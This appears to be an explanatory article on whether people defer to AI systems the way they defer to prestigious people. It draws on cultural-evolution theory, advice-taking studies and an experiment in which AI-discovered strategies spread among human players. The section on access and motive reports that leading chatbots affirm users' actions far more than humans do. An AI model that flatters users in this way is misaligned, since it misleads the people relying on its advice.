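# Human deference to AI systems as prestige-biased social learning

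## Two routes to status, and how people choose whom to learn from

Prestige-biased social learning is the tendency to copy people whom others respect, watch or copy. The idea belongs to the study of cultural evolution, which treats skills, customs and beliefs as things people inherit by learning from one another. Its main source is a theory of status that Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White published in 2001. Status brings deference, which here means adopting another's answer or judgement in place of one's own because of who or what gave it. Anthropologists also use the word for the help, gifts and praise that people offer to those they look up to. People now take advice from AI systems too, and it is unclear how far a theory about hunters and their apprentices explains why they follow that advice.

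### Why learning from others pays

Clever people do badly when they have nobody to learn from. Slate Star Codex Abridged (2019), in a review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, retells its stories of European explorers marooned in unfamiliar country. The explorers usually starved with food all around them, some in Arctic lands that the Inuit knew well, because they lacked tools and hunting methods that no newcomer can invent in one winter.

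Copying also saves time and materials. Someone who works out a better arrow spends time and spoils arrows along the way, while someone who copies the finished arrow avoids nearly all of that. But if everyone only copied, there would soon be nothing new to copy. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025), a modelling paper, treats such copiers as free-riders: where inventing takes more resources than copying, innovation falls, and inventors may respond by keeping their discoveries to themselves.

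Even with plenty to copy, how much a learner gains depends on their choice of demonstrator, the person they learn from. Suppose that five archers in a village hit the target 20, 30, 30, 40 and 80 times in a hundred shots. A beginner who copies one of them perfectly would score 40 on average if they chose the archer at random, and 80 if they chose the best.

In practice, beginners have no record of how skilled each person is. They could watch everybody for a season before choosing whom to learn from, but *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, a study of Maasai herders in Tanzania, points out that this takes a long time and often goes wrong, because single performances are a noisy guide to competence. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, give the example of hunting large, widely scattered game. What a hunter brings home depends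 partly on luck, so a good hunter can look like a bad one for quite a while.

### Knowledge as something to trade

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, propose an "information goods" theory, in which people defer to those with knowledge in exchange for the chance to learn from them. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, describe knowledge as non-rival because a hunter who teaches tracking can still track. The time learners can spend with the hunter, however, is limited.

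Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, describe the theory as three evolutionary steps, each of which creates the conditions for the next. First, as our ancestors got better at learning the details of other people's behaviour, it mattered more whom they learned from. Natural selection therefore favoured people who could rank possible demonstrators by signs of useful skill.

Ranking then led learners to compete for access to the most skilled people. If every learner can see who the best hunter is, they all want to be near that hunter. Selection favoured learners who offered something in return for access, such as help with a canoe, respectful silence in conversation, public praise or a gift. These learners could stand closer and watch longer, and perhaps received some teaching.

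Newcomers can see this deference and learn to use it as a guide. Someone who cannot yet tell a skilled shot from a lucky one can still see whom the others watch, help and imitate, and can start by learning from that person. Henrich and colleagues call this a second-order form of learning, because the newcomer uses other learners' choice of teacher to choose a teacher. People attract their first followers through skill, and those followers then attract more.

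Whom others choose to learn from can be a better guide for a newcomer than the newcomer's own observations. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust* gives the standard reason, which is that such a cue averages over many performances. Suppose one day's hunt reveals a hunter's true skill with a typical error of 20 points, and sixteen learners have each watched a different day. The average of their impressions has a typical error of 20/√16, or 5 points. A newcomer who notices whom the sixteen have chosen to learn from gets much of that accuracy at a glance.

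The sum is valid only if each of the sixteen watched for themselves. If fifteen of them followed the first, the crowd's choice reflects only one day's hunt. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, which tests the theory in an online quiz, hypothesizes for the same reason that copying the most-copied player should help only when earlier copiers could see how well that player had done. The quality of the first copiers' information also matters, and *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* reports a much weaker link between prestige and skill where that information was very poor.

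A learner who has chosen whom to copy still has to decide what to copy. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl who wants to become a great hunter, watching the best hunter in her community. He leaves early in the morning, eats a lot of carrots, says a short prayer before he shoots, rubs charcoal on his face and puts a third feather on his arrows. Some of this helps and some of it surely does not, but she cannot tell which, so she copies most of it. The theory therefore predicts that learners will copy useful and useless habits together. By the same reasoning, Henrich and colleagues expect prestigious people to have influence well outside their expertise.

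Ethnographers described much of this long before the theory existed. Radcliffe-Brown, whom Henrich and colleagues quote, wrote that among the Andaman Islanders a man known for skill in hunting and war, and for generosity and an even temper, had more say on any subject than an older man without those qualities. Younger men attached themselves to him and helped him with his work. Good hunters' opinions also count for a bit more in the Kalahari, even though people there try to stop anyone from rising above the rest. A hunter's band insults the meat he brings home, and a hunter who has had a run of successes takes time off to avoid envy. In Melanesia, the "Big Man" has no office or inherited rank and leads only as long as people choose to follow him. His main following rarely exceeds 80.

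Jiménez and Mesoudi identify a weakness in the idea that learners trade deference for access to experts. If many people court the same expert, each has only a small chance of being taught, and the courtship may hardly be worth the effort. An apprentice might do better with the second-best hunter, who has time to teach. This weakens the explanation of why learners defer to gain access. It affects the explanation of why newcomers notice whom others defer to much less, because a newcomer can often copy a famous hunter's arrows without getting near him.

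### Deference won by threat

Dominance is high status gained by force, threat or control over what others need. It is much older than prestige, and humans share it with many other social animals. Zeng and colleagues use the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, to explain why an animal would submit without a fight.

In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth V. Two "doves" split it, while a "hawk" takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, each wins half the time, and the loser suffers an injury of size C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. If C is greater than V, hawks and doves do equally well when hawks make up a share V/C of the population. With V = 2 and C = 8, that share is a quarter. Animals that can switch between the two roles do better if they use some sign to settle who gives way, such as size, the result of the last fight or who arrived first.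 The animal that gives way then avoids injury. When these relationships form a stable ranking, the result is a dominance hierarchy.

An animal that yields in this way is judging that the dominant animal is dangerous, whether or not that animal knows where the food is. This is the main reason for distinguishing dominance from prestige. People also feel differently about the two, since they fear and avoid dominant people but admire prestigious people and try to get close to them. An employee who obeys a bully can still think the bully is wrong, but tends to shift their own opinion toward that of an expert they respect.

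The distinction between dominance and prestige is not always clear. People sometimes go along with an admired expert's wishes while privately disagreeing, to stay in favour. One person can also have both kinds of status. A teacher who controls rewards and punishments may frighten some students and impress others. A leader can turn devoted followers against outsiders, and Zeng and colleagues add that fame often brings wealth and office, which give famous people the power to harm others.

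Humans have also made bullying risky. Zeng and colleagues describe hunter-gatherers who respond to domineering behaviour with criticism, then ridicule, then exclusion, and in extreme cases execution. Language lets weaker people plan together against a stronger one, and weapons such as poisoned arrows make physical strength much less of an advantage. For these reasons, some researchers doubt that coercion matters much for status among humans.

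### Both routes in a laboratory

In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) set out to test two accounts of how people gain influence in groups. In the first, groups give influence only to members who seem competent and generous. In the second, influence comes from intimidation. If only competence matters, dominance should have no effect on influence, or a negative one, once prestige is accounted for. If only intimidation matters, prestige should make no difference.

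The experimenters put 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first worked alone on an exercise called Lost on the Moon, ranking 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a $5 bonus for each member if it scored well. Afterwards the members rated one another on eight statements about dominance ("I am afraid of him/her") and eight about prestige ("I respect and admire him/her"), and rated who had led the task. Two research assistants who did not know the students or the hypotheses watched videos of the group tasks and gave their own ratings.

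Ratings of influence can mislead, so Cheng and colleagues added a measure from the task itself:

influence = −(|a₁ − g₁| + |a₂ − g₂| + … + |a₁₅ − g₁₅|)

Here a is the rank a member privately gave an item and g is the rank the group finally gave it. A score of zero means the group's final list matched that member's exactly. The average score was about −38, or two and a half places of difference per item.

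These are the correlations with group members' ratings of each other's dominance and prestige:

| Measure | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members rated it | .68 | .57 |
| Influence, as outside observers rated it | .57 | .38 |
| Influence on the group's ranking | .17 | .17 |
| Liking by group members | −.06 | .73 |
| Liking by outside observers | −.18 | .38 |

Dominance and prestige correlated at .01, so how much a student frightened people did not predict how much they respected that student. Both were associated with influence, even when Cheng and colleagues put them in one model and accounted for differences between groups. Only prestige was associated with being liked, so a student whom others feared could influence the group without being liked.

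The large correlations in this study come from ratings, and the group members gave theirs after they had seen who led. On the task measure the correlations drop to .17. Dominance and prestige together accounted for 84% of the variation in rated influence but only 12% of the variation in actual influence on the ranking. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the task effect is smaller because people resist overturning a decision they have already made in private. The task measure is also flawed, since a student whose private list happened to be typical would end up close to the group's list without persuading anybody. Dominance ratings were low, averaging 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, as one would expect among strangers who have no power over each other. The study is decent evidence that fear and respect are separate and that both are associated with influence, but it cannot show what happens when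 the threat is serious.

Later work has not settled whether dominance brings status, though both sides accept that valued skills do. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) finds support for competence-based theories and little for theories with two pathways, while Zeng and colleagues review evidence from infants, children and adults and conclude that dominance still matters. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both kinds of hierarchy outside the laboratory, but neither was related to knowledge of the task at hand.

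Researchers also disagree somewhat about what prestige rewards. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, a study of social networks in rural Colombia, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) tie prestige to the ability to confer benefits in general, of which knowledge is only one. Henrich and colleagues accept that people also gain prestige from other things, such as a wide circle of useful friends. But they still argue that information is central, because otherwise it is hard to explain why young children use prestige cues to decide whom to imitate.

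In a second study, Cheng and colleagues fitted 59 other students with eye trackers and showed them six 20-second clips of three people doing the moon task. Each extra point of perceived prestige went with 1.94 more seconds of gaze, after allowing for how much the person spoke and where the person sat, and each extra point of perceived dominance went with 2.11 more seconds. People watch both those they admire and those they fear, so a newcomer who goes only by glances cannot be sure which kind of person is getting the attention.

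### The signs people go by

Success bias is the tendency to copy whoever is seen to perform best, as when a young footballer takes up the training routine of the league's top scorer. Prestige bias is the tendency to copy whoever others respect, attend to or copy. A new employee shows this bias when she takes her questions to the colleague everyone in the office consults, before she has seen any of that colleague's work.

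"Prestige" is a technical term here and has little to do with luxury or fame. In experiments with children by Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), the only difference between the two demonstrators was that bystanders looked more at the "prestigious" one.

Jiménez and Mesoudi distinguish two kinds of cues that learners use to judge skill. First-order cues belong to the demonstrator, like a doctor's title or a confident voice. Second-order cues come from how other people treat the demonstrator, such as everyone at a meeting turning to the same engineer when a technical question comes up.

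People can read first-order cues quickly but also easily misread them. Some cues depend on the setting. A suit that impresses people in a bank won't impress them at a punk concert, and age is a fair sign of knowledge only where life changes slowly. Other cues can be faked. Anyone can practise a confident manner, and people who profit from being believed have a reason to. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, generosity is an exception because it requires giving something up.

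Second-order cues are harder to fake because the demonstrator does not control them. A man can choose to sound confident, but to fake the respect of twenty neighbours who spend their afternoons helping him with his canoe, he would have to deceive or pay all of them. The neighbours give up their own time and can stop helping when he disappoints them, so the cue also stays up to date in a way that a diploma does not. Signs of attention that take little effort, such as glances, are less reliable, partly because people also glance at those they fear.

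If people choose whom to learn from sensibly, they should copy those who get the best results (success bias) when they can see results directly. They should fall back on prestige, copying those whom others follow, when results are hidden, slow to appear or hard to interpret. Jiménez and Mesoudi find mixed evidence that people copy in this way.

### Putting a number on deference

Most research on advice measures reliance, meaning how often or how far a person's final answer follows the advice. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes the usual design, the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", estimates an unknown quantity. The judge then sees an estimate that an advisor made independently and gives a final answer, which may differ from the first.

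The usual measure is the weight of advice: the distance the judge moved, divided by the distance to the adviser's answer.

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a judge first estimates 150, an adviser says 163 and the judge settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so the advice gets a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it outright. It is undefined when the adviser agrees with the judge's first answer, because the formula then divides by zero. For questions with a few fixed answers, researchers instead count how often people who disagreed with the adviser switch to the adviser's answer.

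People tend to move toward an adviser's answer less than they should. The average weight they give advice is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, although a judge with an equally good and independent adviser would do best, on average, by weighting both opinions equally. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, likewise found that people gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. Someone who adopts an adviser's answer whole is therefore giving it far more weight than the average person in these studies does.

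An average can hide the people who adopt advice outright. A mean weight of 0.3 may come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopted it fully and seven who ignored it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking in two stages. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and a judge who compromises then chooses how far to move. For studying deference, the share of outright adopters is often more informative than the mean.

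The weight of advice also doesn't measure why a judge moved. A judge who moves from 150 to 163 may admire the adviser, fear the adviser, or just think 163 is a sensible number. To distinguish these reasons, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same and vary something else, such as the name attached to it, the adviser's record, or the number of other people who appear to have followed it.

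## The case that people defer to AI as they defer to prestigious people

According to the prestige account, people follow an AI system for much the same reasons that a beginner follows the most respected hunter in the village. They choose to consult it, they can't easily check what it tells them, it seems skilled, and they can see that many other people use it.

### Why the conditions look right

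According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, prestige bias should appear only when the task is hard and matters to the learner, and when working out the answer alone and judging the demonstrator's skill directly are both demanding or difficult. They describe an experiment by Acerbi and Tehrani in which people rated how much they liked quotations attributed either to a famous person, such as Van Gogh, or to an invented name. The names made no detectable difference, perhaps because people can decide whether they like a quotation without an expert's help.

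Many of the questions people ask AI meet these conditions. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. Trying the combination is dangerous, reading the pharmacology would take weeks, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. The person may never discover the mistake, because a risky combination does not harm everyone who takes it. Someone who asks for a joke can judge it at once, so the theory gives little reason to expect the chatbot's prestige to matter in that case.

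When learners can't easily tell how successful a demonstrator is, they have to rely on other cues about the demonstrator. *Formalising prestige bias*, a modelling paper, gives the example of choosing a racket because a player from one's home town uses it. With chatbots, the most obvious cue is the writing. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, compare chatbot users with factory operators, who train on a machine, know what it is for and adjust their trust as they watch it work. Chatbot users mostly have only the conversation to judge by. Gulati and Oliver argue that these users take smooth, relevant prose as a sign of intelligence, and infer accuracy from unrelated merits such as politeness. They conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher than trust in industrial machines, forms faster and matches performance less closely. Their paper draws on earlier research and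 reports no new experiment.

Fluent prose is a first-order cue. Second-order cues, such as seeing other people use AI, are plentiful too. Hundreds of millions of people use AI tools each week, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, so even someone who has never opened a chatbot has probably watched a colleague consult one.

People also learn from machines. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that the quality of professional players' decisions, as measured by a stronger program, had hardly improved since 1950 but rose suddenly after the match. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's strategies and also began to make moves unlike either its play or earlier human play. But Go has clear winners, so players who studied AlphaGo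 were copying a proven winner, which is success bias. Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no score to show how well it answered.

Under the theory, learners should also pick up useless habits along with useful ones, like the girl who puts a third feather on her arrows. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, report that chatbots have begun to influence how people talk. This could be the same sort of copying, but people also pick up phrases from advertisements they don't respect. It is unclear whether prestige drives this kind of copying even among humans. Jiménez and Mesoudi review one experiment in which five-year-olds copied pointless actions more from their head teacher than from adults of low rank. In another experiment they review, children copied such actions just as often from an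 adult bystanders ignored as from one bystanders watched.

### From respected people to machines

The claim that people defer to AI systems as they defer to respected people is an inference from the theory of prestige among humans. Brinkmann and colleagues, who include Henrich, come closest to making it. They describe chatbots as "cultural models", meaning demonstrators, and list prestige among the cues people use to choose whom to copy. They do not ask whether an AI system can have prestige.

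Other papers have applied related ideas. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) starts from Alan Rogers's 1988 result that copying others, though easier than learning alone, leaves a population no fitter than one in which everybody learns alone, and models a society in which people can also learn from an AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that relying on generative AI reduces the variety of what people produce and so slows the growth of culture. Neither gives prestige a role. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026) uses Henrich and Gil-White's theory, but to model how people signal status to one another.

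*Prestige over merit* (2025) found that a language model rated the same manuscript more favourably when it carried the name of a prestigious university. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compare how far language models defer to human experts and to other models. These papers do not establish how people behave, but someone who asks such a model which research to believe may indirectly adopt its preference for famous universities.

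Whether prestige bias would extend to machines depends partly on where the bias comes from. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that biases in social learning are either inborn and general or learned from one's culture and specific. If people have a general tendency to attend to whatever others attend to, a popular machine should benefit as a popular person does. If each culture teaches its members whom to respect, deference to AI should vary between countries and change with attitudes to AI. Prestige bias could extend to machines in either case. A more basic doubt, which *Rethinking Prestige Bias* takes up, is whether the bias is as systematic and widespread among people as some researchers have claimed.

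### An experiment on status and AI

Sociologists have been more willing to treat AI as something that can have status. Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024), in *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, define status as esteem that comes from a place in a ranking of social categories. A painting or a wine can have status, though neither has beliefs or motives. People only need to put the thing in a category, expect a certain competence from that category and value the thing accordingly. This definition is broader than Henrich and Gil-White's idea of prestige, which depends on somebody having something to teach.

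Schenk and colleagues asked 578 German speakers to read six short scenarios each. In one, a hospital used a self-learning AI, without supervision, to diagnose cancer. Others concerned a recruitment agency hiring staff and a newspaper checking facts. The researchers varied whether an AI, a simple computer program or a human did the work, and whether the organisation ranked near the top or the bottom. They also varied the agent's name, whether it gave reasons, whether it made more mistakes about people with a migration background, and whether the case ended well. Participants rated how morally acceptable it was for the organisation to use that agent, on a scale from 1 to 7.

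These are the changes in the rating, in points, that went with each feature:

| Feature of the scenario | AI | Simple program | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation near the top of its ranking | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.22 |
| Agent gave its reasons | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.60 |
| Agent was biased | −0.77 | −0.89 | −1.74 |
| Case ended badly | −1.12 | −0.85 | −1.36 |

A top ranking made the AI more acceptable by a fifth of a point, with a standard error of 0.09, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.4. The effect of a bad outcome was more than five times as large. Calling the AI Paul or Claudia instead of giving it a serial number made no significant difference.

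If people use status to judge quality they cannot see, status should matter more for an unfamiliar technology than for a human doctor. Schenk and colleagues considered this and found that the effect of status did not differ significantly between the three agents. They think it more likely that people expect a top hospital to do well and so judge the same events more kindly. This is only weak evidence against the prestige account, because every scenario revealed how the case turned out. The ranking might have mattered more if participants had not known the outcome, since that is when prestige should matter most under the theory.

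A bigger problem is that the study did not measure deference, because participants never received an answer from the AI that they could adopt or reject. The status also belonged to the hospital, agency or newspaper that used the system, and the scenarios did not specify who had made it. The University of Lucerne's public summary, *Social status shapes moral perceptions of AI*, suggests that people might trust AI more if reputable institutions back it, but the study's ratings can't establish this.

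Approval and influence can diverge. In the Lucerne study, a human doing the same job scored 1.17 points higher than an AI, a larger difference than a bad outcome made. Yet Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that language models persuaded participants with everyday moral dilemmas as much as human advisers did, though participants rated the humans as more trustworthy. On a simple prestige account, the more trusted adviser should be more persuasive. That account could still be right if the models' reasons persuaded participants, because that would not be deference.

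### Five predictions

Jiménez and Mesoudi list eleven predictions that others had drawn from the theory of prestige bias in humans and add eleven of their own. Five falsifiable predictions about AI can be derived from these.

If people defer to AI as they defer to prestigious people, they should rely on its accuracy when they can see it, and on indirect cues such as a confident tone, a well-known name or a large number of users when they can't. It would count against this prediction if a famous name influenced people no more when the AI's record was hidden than when it was shown.

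Even with human demonstrators, people only partly behave this way. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi in which players designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons. Players could see how long others had spent looking at each rival design, and tended to copy the ones that drew the most attention. In the third season they could also see the designs' scores, and they used attention and scores about equally, even though attention was unrelated to score. The players may have carried over a habit from the first two seasons, or from everyday life.

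If people defer to AI as they defer to prestigious people, they should follow an AI's advice more when they believe many others rely on it. The growth of the big chatbots is a poor test of this, because a better product gains users even if nobody looks at what others are doing, and some products come preinstalled on people's devices. An experimenter would have to randomly assign people to be told that many or few others rely on a system, then give everyone the same advice. If both groups followed the advice equally, the prediction would be wrong.

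If people defer to AI as they defer to prestigious people, an AI that has proved itself in one field should have influence in others. The evidence that prestige spreads this way among humans is also thin. In Chudek and colleagues' second study, young children followed an adult whom bystanders had watched, but only in the kind of choice, food or objects, in which they had seen that adult express preferences. Jiménez and Mesoudi think influence could spread between fields for two reasons. Learners may copy everything about a successful person because they can't tell what made that person successful, in which case influence should spread most into fields where skill is hard to judge. Or learners may infer a general ability, like intelligence, that helps with many tasks. That inference has some basis for a chatbot, since the same model can write code and explain a tax form.

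It would count against this prediction if people who had watched an AI answer tax questions well gave its diet advice no more weight than people who had not. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for healthcare, criminal justice or moral questions. This difference does not refute the prediction, because an AI could start with less influence in medicine and still gain some there from its success elsewhere.

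The prestige account predicts that novices will rely on AI more than experts do, although versions of the theory about humans disagree on this point. In one version, inexperienced people rely most on prestige because they know the least themselves. In another, people first learn from parents and neighbours, who are easy to reach, and seek out experts only later. Jiménez and Mesoudi also describe a study in which art experts liked portraits more when told that they belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, while the museum's name had little influence on laypeople. They suggest that the influence of prestige depends on whether the task is both difficult and important to the person.

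AI removes one reason for this disagreement. Beginners can reach a chatbot as easily as a parent, so they need not delay asking the expert. This suggests that they will rely on chatbots from the start. But beginners have reason to take more advice from any competent source, so a test of prestige has to measure how much the adviser's name or popularity influences them. If these influenced specialists just as much, on questions that both groups found hard and cared about, the prediction that prestige influences beginners more would be wrong.

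Finally, an AI should lose standing when people see it make mistakes, because on this theory visible results should count for more than reputation. The prediction fails if people watch an AI get a task clearly wrong several times and still follow it on that task as before. It would also be hard to reconcile the theory with an AI losing all its standing after one mistake. If many users' respect sums up many performances, one bad answer should not outweigh it.

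Any test of this should measure whether people follow the AI's answers, not just whether they admire it. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a Tsimane village in Bolivia where people still respected good hunters although hunting had become less important. But hunting skill no longer gave a man influence when the community met to settle disputes, while schooling and fluent Spanish did.

If one of these predictions fails, either the theory is wrong about people in general or AI differs from a respected person. An experiment with only an AI adviser cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it needs a second group that receives the same advice, with the same cues, from a human.

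### Access, motive and the bearer of prestige

*The evolution of prestige* proposes that learners defer to skilled people and "sycophantically ingratiate themselves" with them in exchange for access. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite a consistent study of students in four-person project groups, in which those who thought they had little expertise gave more help to the members they considered experts. Chatbot users don't have to earn access this way. Access is free or costs a subscription, and one person's question rarely keeps another person from asking theirs. Any flattery tends to come from the chatbot, since Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did.

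As a result, the theory's explanation of why learners court experts barely applies to AI. Its explanation of why newcomers watch whom others follow still applies, because it requires only that newcomers can see whom many others follow.

But cheap access also makes a system's popularity a worse guide to its quality. A hunter's helpers give up their afternoons, while people who open a free app give up very little, so their numbers may reflect convenience more than quality. The number of paying subscribers is somewhat better evidence. Most users also can't check the answers they get, so they may know no more about the system's accuracy than a newcomer who relies on their numbers.

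Human experts and AI systems also differ in their motives. A human expert gains from having followers, and so has a reason to be generous and to protect their reputation. An AI doesn't necessarily want status, though it might come to behave as if it did. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether such systems could form status hierarchies among themselves. The company behind the AI does want users. Gulati and Oliver compare a chatbot to a highly skilled salesperson whose goals the deploying organisation sets, and they point to plans for advertising in ChatGPT's answers. The comparison is a little one-sided, since a company can also lose customers if they notice that its product is often wrong. Until they notice, though, a pleasant answer may keep them as well as a correct one.

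Prestige bias can work without any motive in the demonstrator, because learners take their cue from the behaviour of other learners. An apparent lack of motive may be part of AI's appeal. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) found that participants with more trust in AI had less trust in human sources such as priests, peers and adults. The analysis was exploratory and cannot show that distrust of people caused the trust in AI. If it did, distrust would be a rival explanation to prestige, since people who turn to AI because they think other people are biased have no obvious reason to care how many of those people use it.

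It is also unclear what exactly has the prestige. A hunter's name and skill belong to the same man, and his skill changes little from week to week. But a company can replace the model behind a chatbot and keep the name, or sell one model under several names. Users might respect a particular version of the model, its brand, the company that made it, or the hospital that uses it. Schenk and colleagues' idea of AI as a status category adds the possibility that people respect or distrust AI as a whole.

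How people react to an AI system's mistakes could show whether they attach prestige to the version, the company, or AI in general. If they attach it to the version, they shouldn't blame a new release for its predecessor's mistakes. If they attach it to the company, an error by one product should make them rely less on all the others, and if they attach it to AI in general, they should rely less on competitors' products too. An experimenter could test this by letting one system make mistakes and then offering people identical advice under different labels.

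A reputation is a better guide to ability when the people who formed it have observed the person or system it describes. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim with a bow, the strength of his pull and his knowledge of animal calls, though not his eyesight. His neighbours had formed their opinion by watching the same man the researchers later tested. When a new model takes over an old one's name, it inherits a reputation formed by people who have never used the new model.

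## The case that people follow AI because it performs well

The simplest alternative to the prestige account is that people follow AI because it gives good answers. On this view, people treat a chatbot as an instrument, the way a carpenter treats a spirit level. The carpenter trusts the level because it has been right before, and doesn't admire it or care how many other carpenters own one.

In another version of this view, people treat AI as they would a skilled person. They copy whoever gets the best results, a tendency called success bias, and AI now often does. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, also separates AI as a tool from AI as an agent that makes some decisions itself, and lists capability among the characteristics that affect whether people accept AI. Neither version needs prestige to explain why people follow AI.

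The prestige account and its rival both predict that people go by results when they can see them. The two accounts differ on what people do when they have no record to go by, and when an AI is popular but has a poor record, or the reverse.

### A strategy that people rarely find

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people would learn from a machine when its score was their only basis for choosing it. They needed a problem that machines could solve and people usually couldn't, but whose solution people could learn.

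The researchers chose a game in which players moved through a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. Each link changed a player's score by -50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. Players had ten moves and could see only the links leading out of their current node. They could reach the 400-point links only after taking at least three losses.

A player who always took the best link in sight could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who accepted three losses at the start could earn up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

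People dislike losses, so they rarely tried paths with several losses. Brinkmann and colleagues compared the players' practice games with the same number of random walks through the networks. Exactly three losses occurred in 736 of the random walks but only 260 of the games. Players in the founding generation, who practised the longest, avoided losses more as they practised. One wrote that choosing negative links "makes no sense, after all".

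The machines were programs that learned by trial and error. They trained on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while people managed six. They also began by taking the best link in sight and found the better strategy later in training.

Brinkmann and colleagues recruited 1,155 people in Britain and the United States and formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were human.

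Players in the four later generations practised alone on two networks and then chose a demonstrator from five players drawn at random from the previous generation. All five were shown with the same symbol, and each with an average score. The players knew some demonstrators might be machines but not which ones. They watched their demonstrator solve a network, repeated its moves, and tried the network themselves. After four rounds of this they solved four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. Nobody met the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

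Most players chose whom to learn from by score. Of all the learners, 86.7% chose the highest scorer they saw, compared with about 20% expected from random choice among five. In the first generation that could learn from machines, 90% chose a machine, compared with 37.5% expected from random choice, since machines held three of the eight places.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every later generation. In the other six, at least one person in the next generation learned it, but nobody was using it by the end.

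Across the four learning generations, players in mixed populations scored about 309 points more per network than players in human-only ones. The gap was 405 points in the first of these generations and 229 in the last. By then, every player in the mixed populations had a line of teachers going back to a machine, even in the six populations that had lost the strategy. Choosing a good teacher was therefore not enough, because at some point in those six populations a learner failed to pick up what the teacher did.

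People may want to copy a machine because it scores well, but its method can still be hard to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues saw this difficulty in their pilot studies. In an early version of the game, only 4 of 10 people could reproduce or describe the strategy, even after the experimenters explained it in writing. The researchers had to simplify the game several times before most people could learn the strategy.

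### What the players could not see

The experiment shows that a machine can influence people without prestige. A score was enough to attract learners to demonstrators that had no names, fluent prose or visible followers.

But the experiment cannot show that prestige adds nothing, because the players had no prestige cue. They saw five symbols that were identical except for their scores, and almost any theory of social learning, including Henrich and Gil-White's, predicts that people will then go by the score. To find out whether prestige also matters, an experimenter would have to show players how many earlier players had chosen each demonstrator, and vary that number independently of the score. Morgan and colleagues (2026) examine the related question of whether people trust an AI because others trust it.

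Hiding the machines' identity also prevented players from acting on a dislike of learning from machines or a belief that machines are infallible. The 90% who chose a machine chose it for its high score. That figure could have been higher or lower if the machines had been labelled.

The players also had unusually good information. They saw true scores from the same kind of task they were about to face, and they could then try the strategy and see what it earned. Someone who asks a chatbot about two medicines has no such score and usually no safe way to test the answer. For the performance account to hold outside the laboratory, people must be able to tell good advisers from bad ones with much less evidence. Jones and colleagues (2026) examine whether they can.

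Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows why good information matters. A simulated learner picks demonstrator *i*, whose result is rᵢ, with a probability proportional to

exp(rᵢ / τ)

where τ measures how little the learner cares about differences in results. Suppose one demonstrator's result is half a point better than another's. With τ = 0.1, the learner favours the better one by about 148 to 1, and with τ = 0.4 by only about 3.5 to 1. When simulated learners were less choosy, or when luck had more influence on results, strategies that were hard to learn tended to die out. This mattered most when machines were present only at the start. If machines stayed in every generation, learners could keep going back to them.

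The players may not have been deferring at all. They began by copying a high scorer, but then used the method on new networks with no machine to consult. After learning from a demonstrator, 39.8% of players in the mixed populations described the idea of accepting losses in their own words, compared with 1.9% in the human-only ones. One wrote that they had first tried another way, but that "player 2's method is best".

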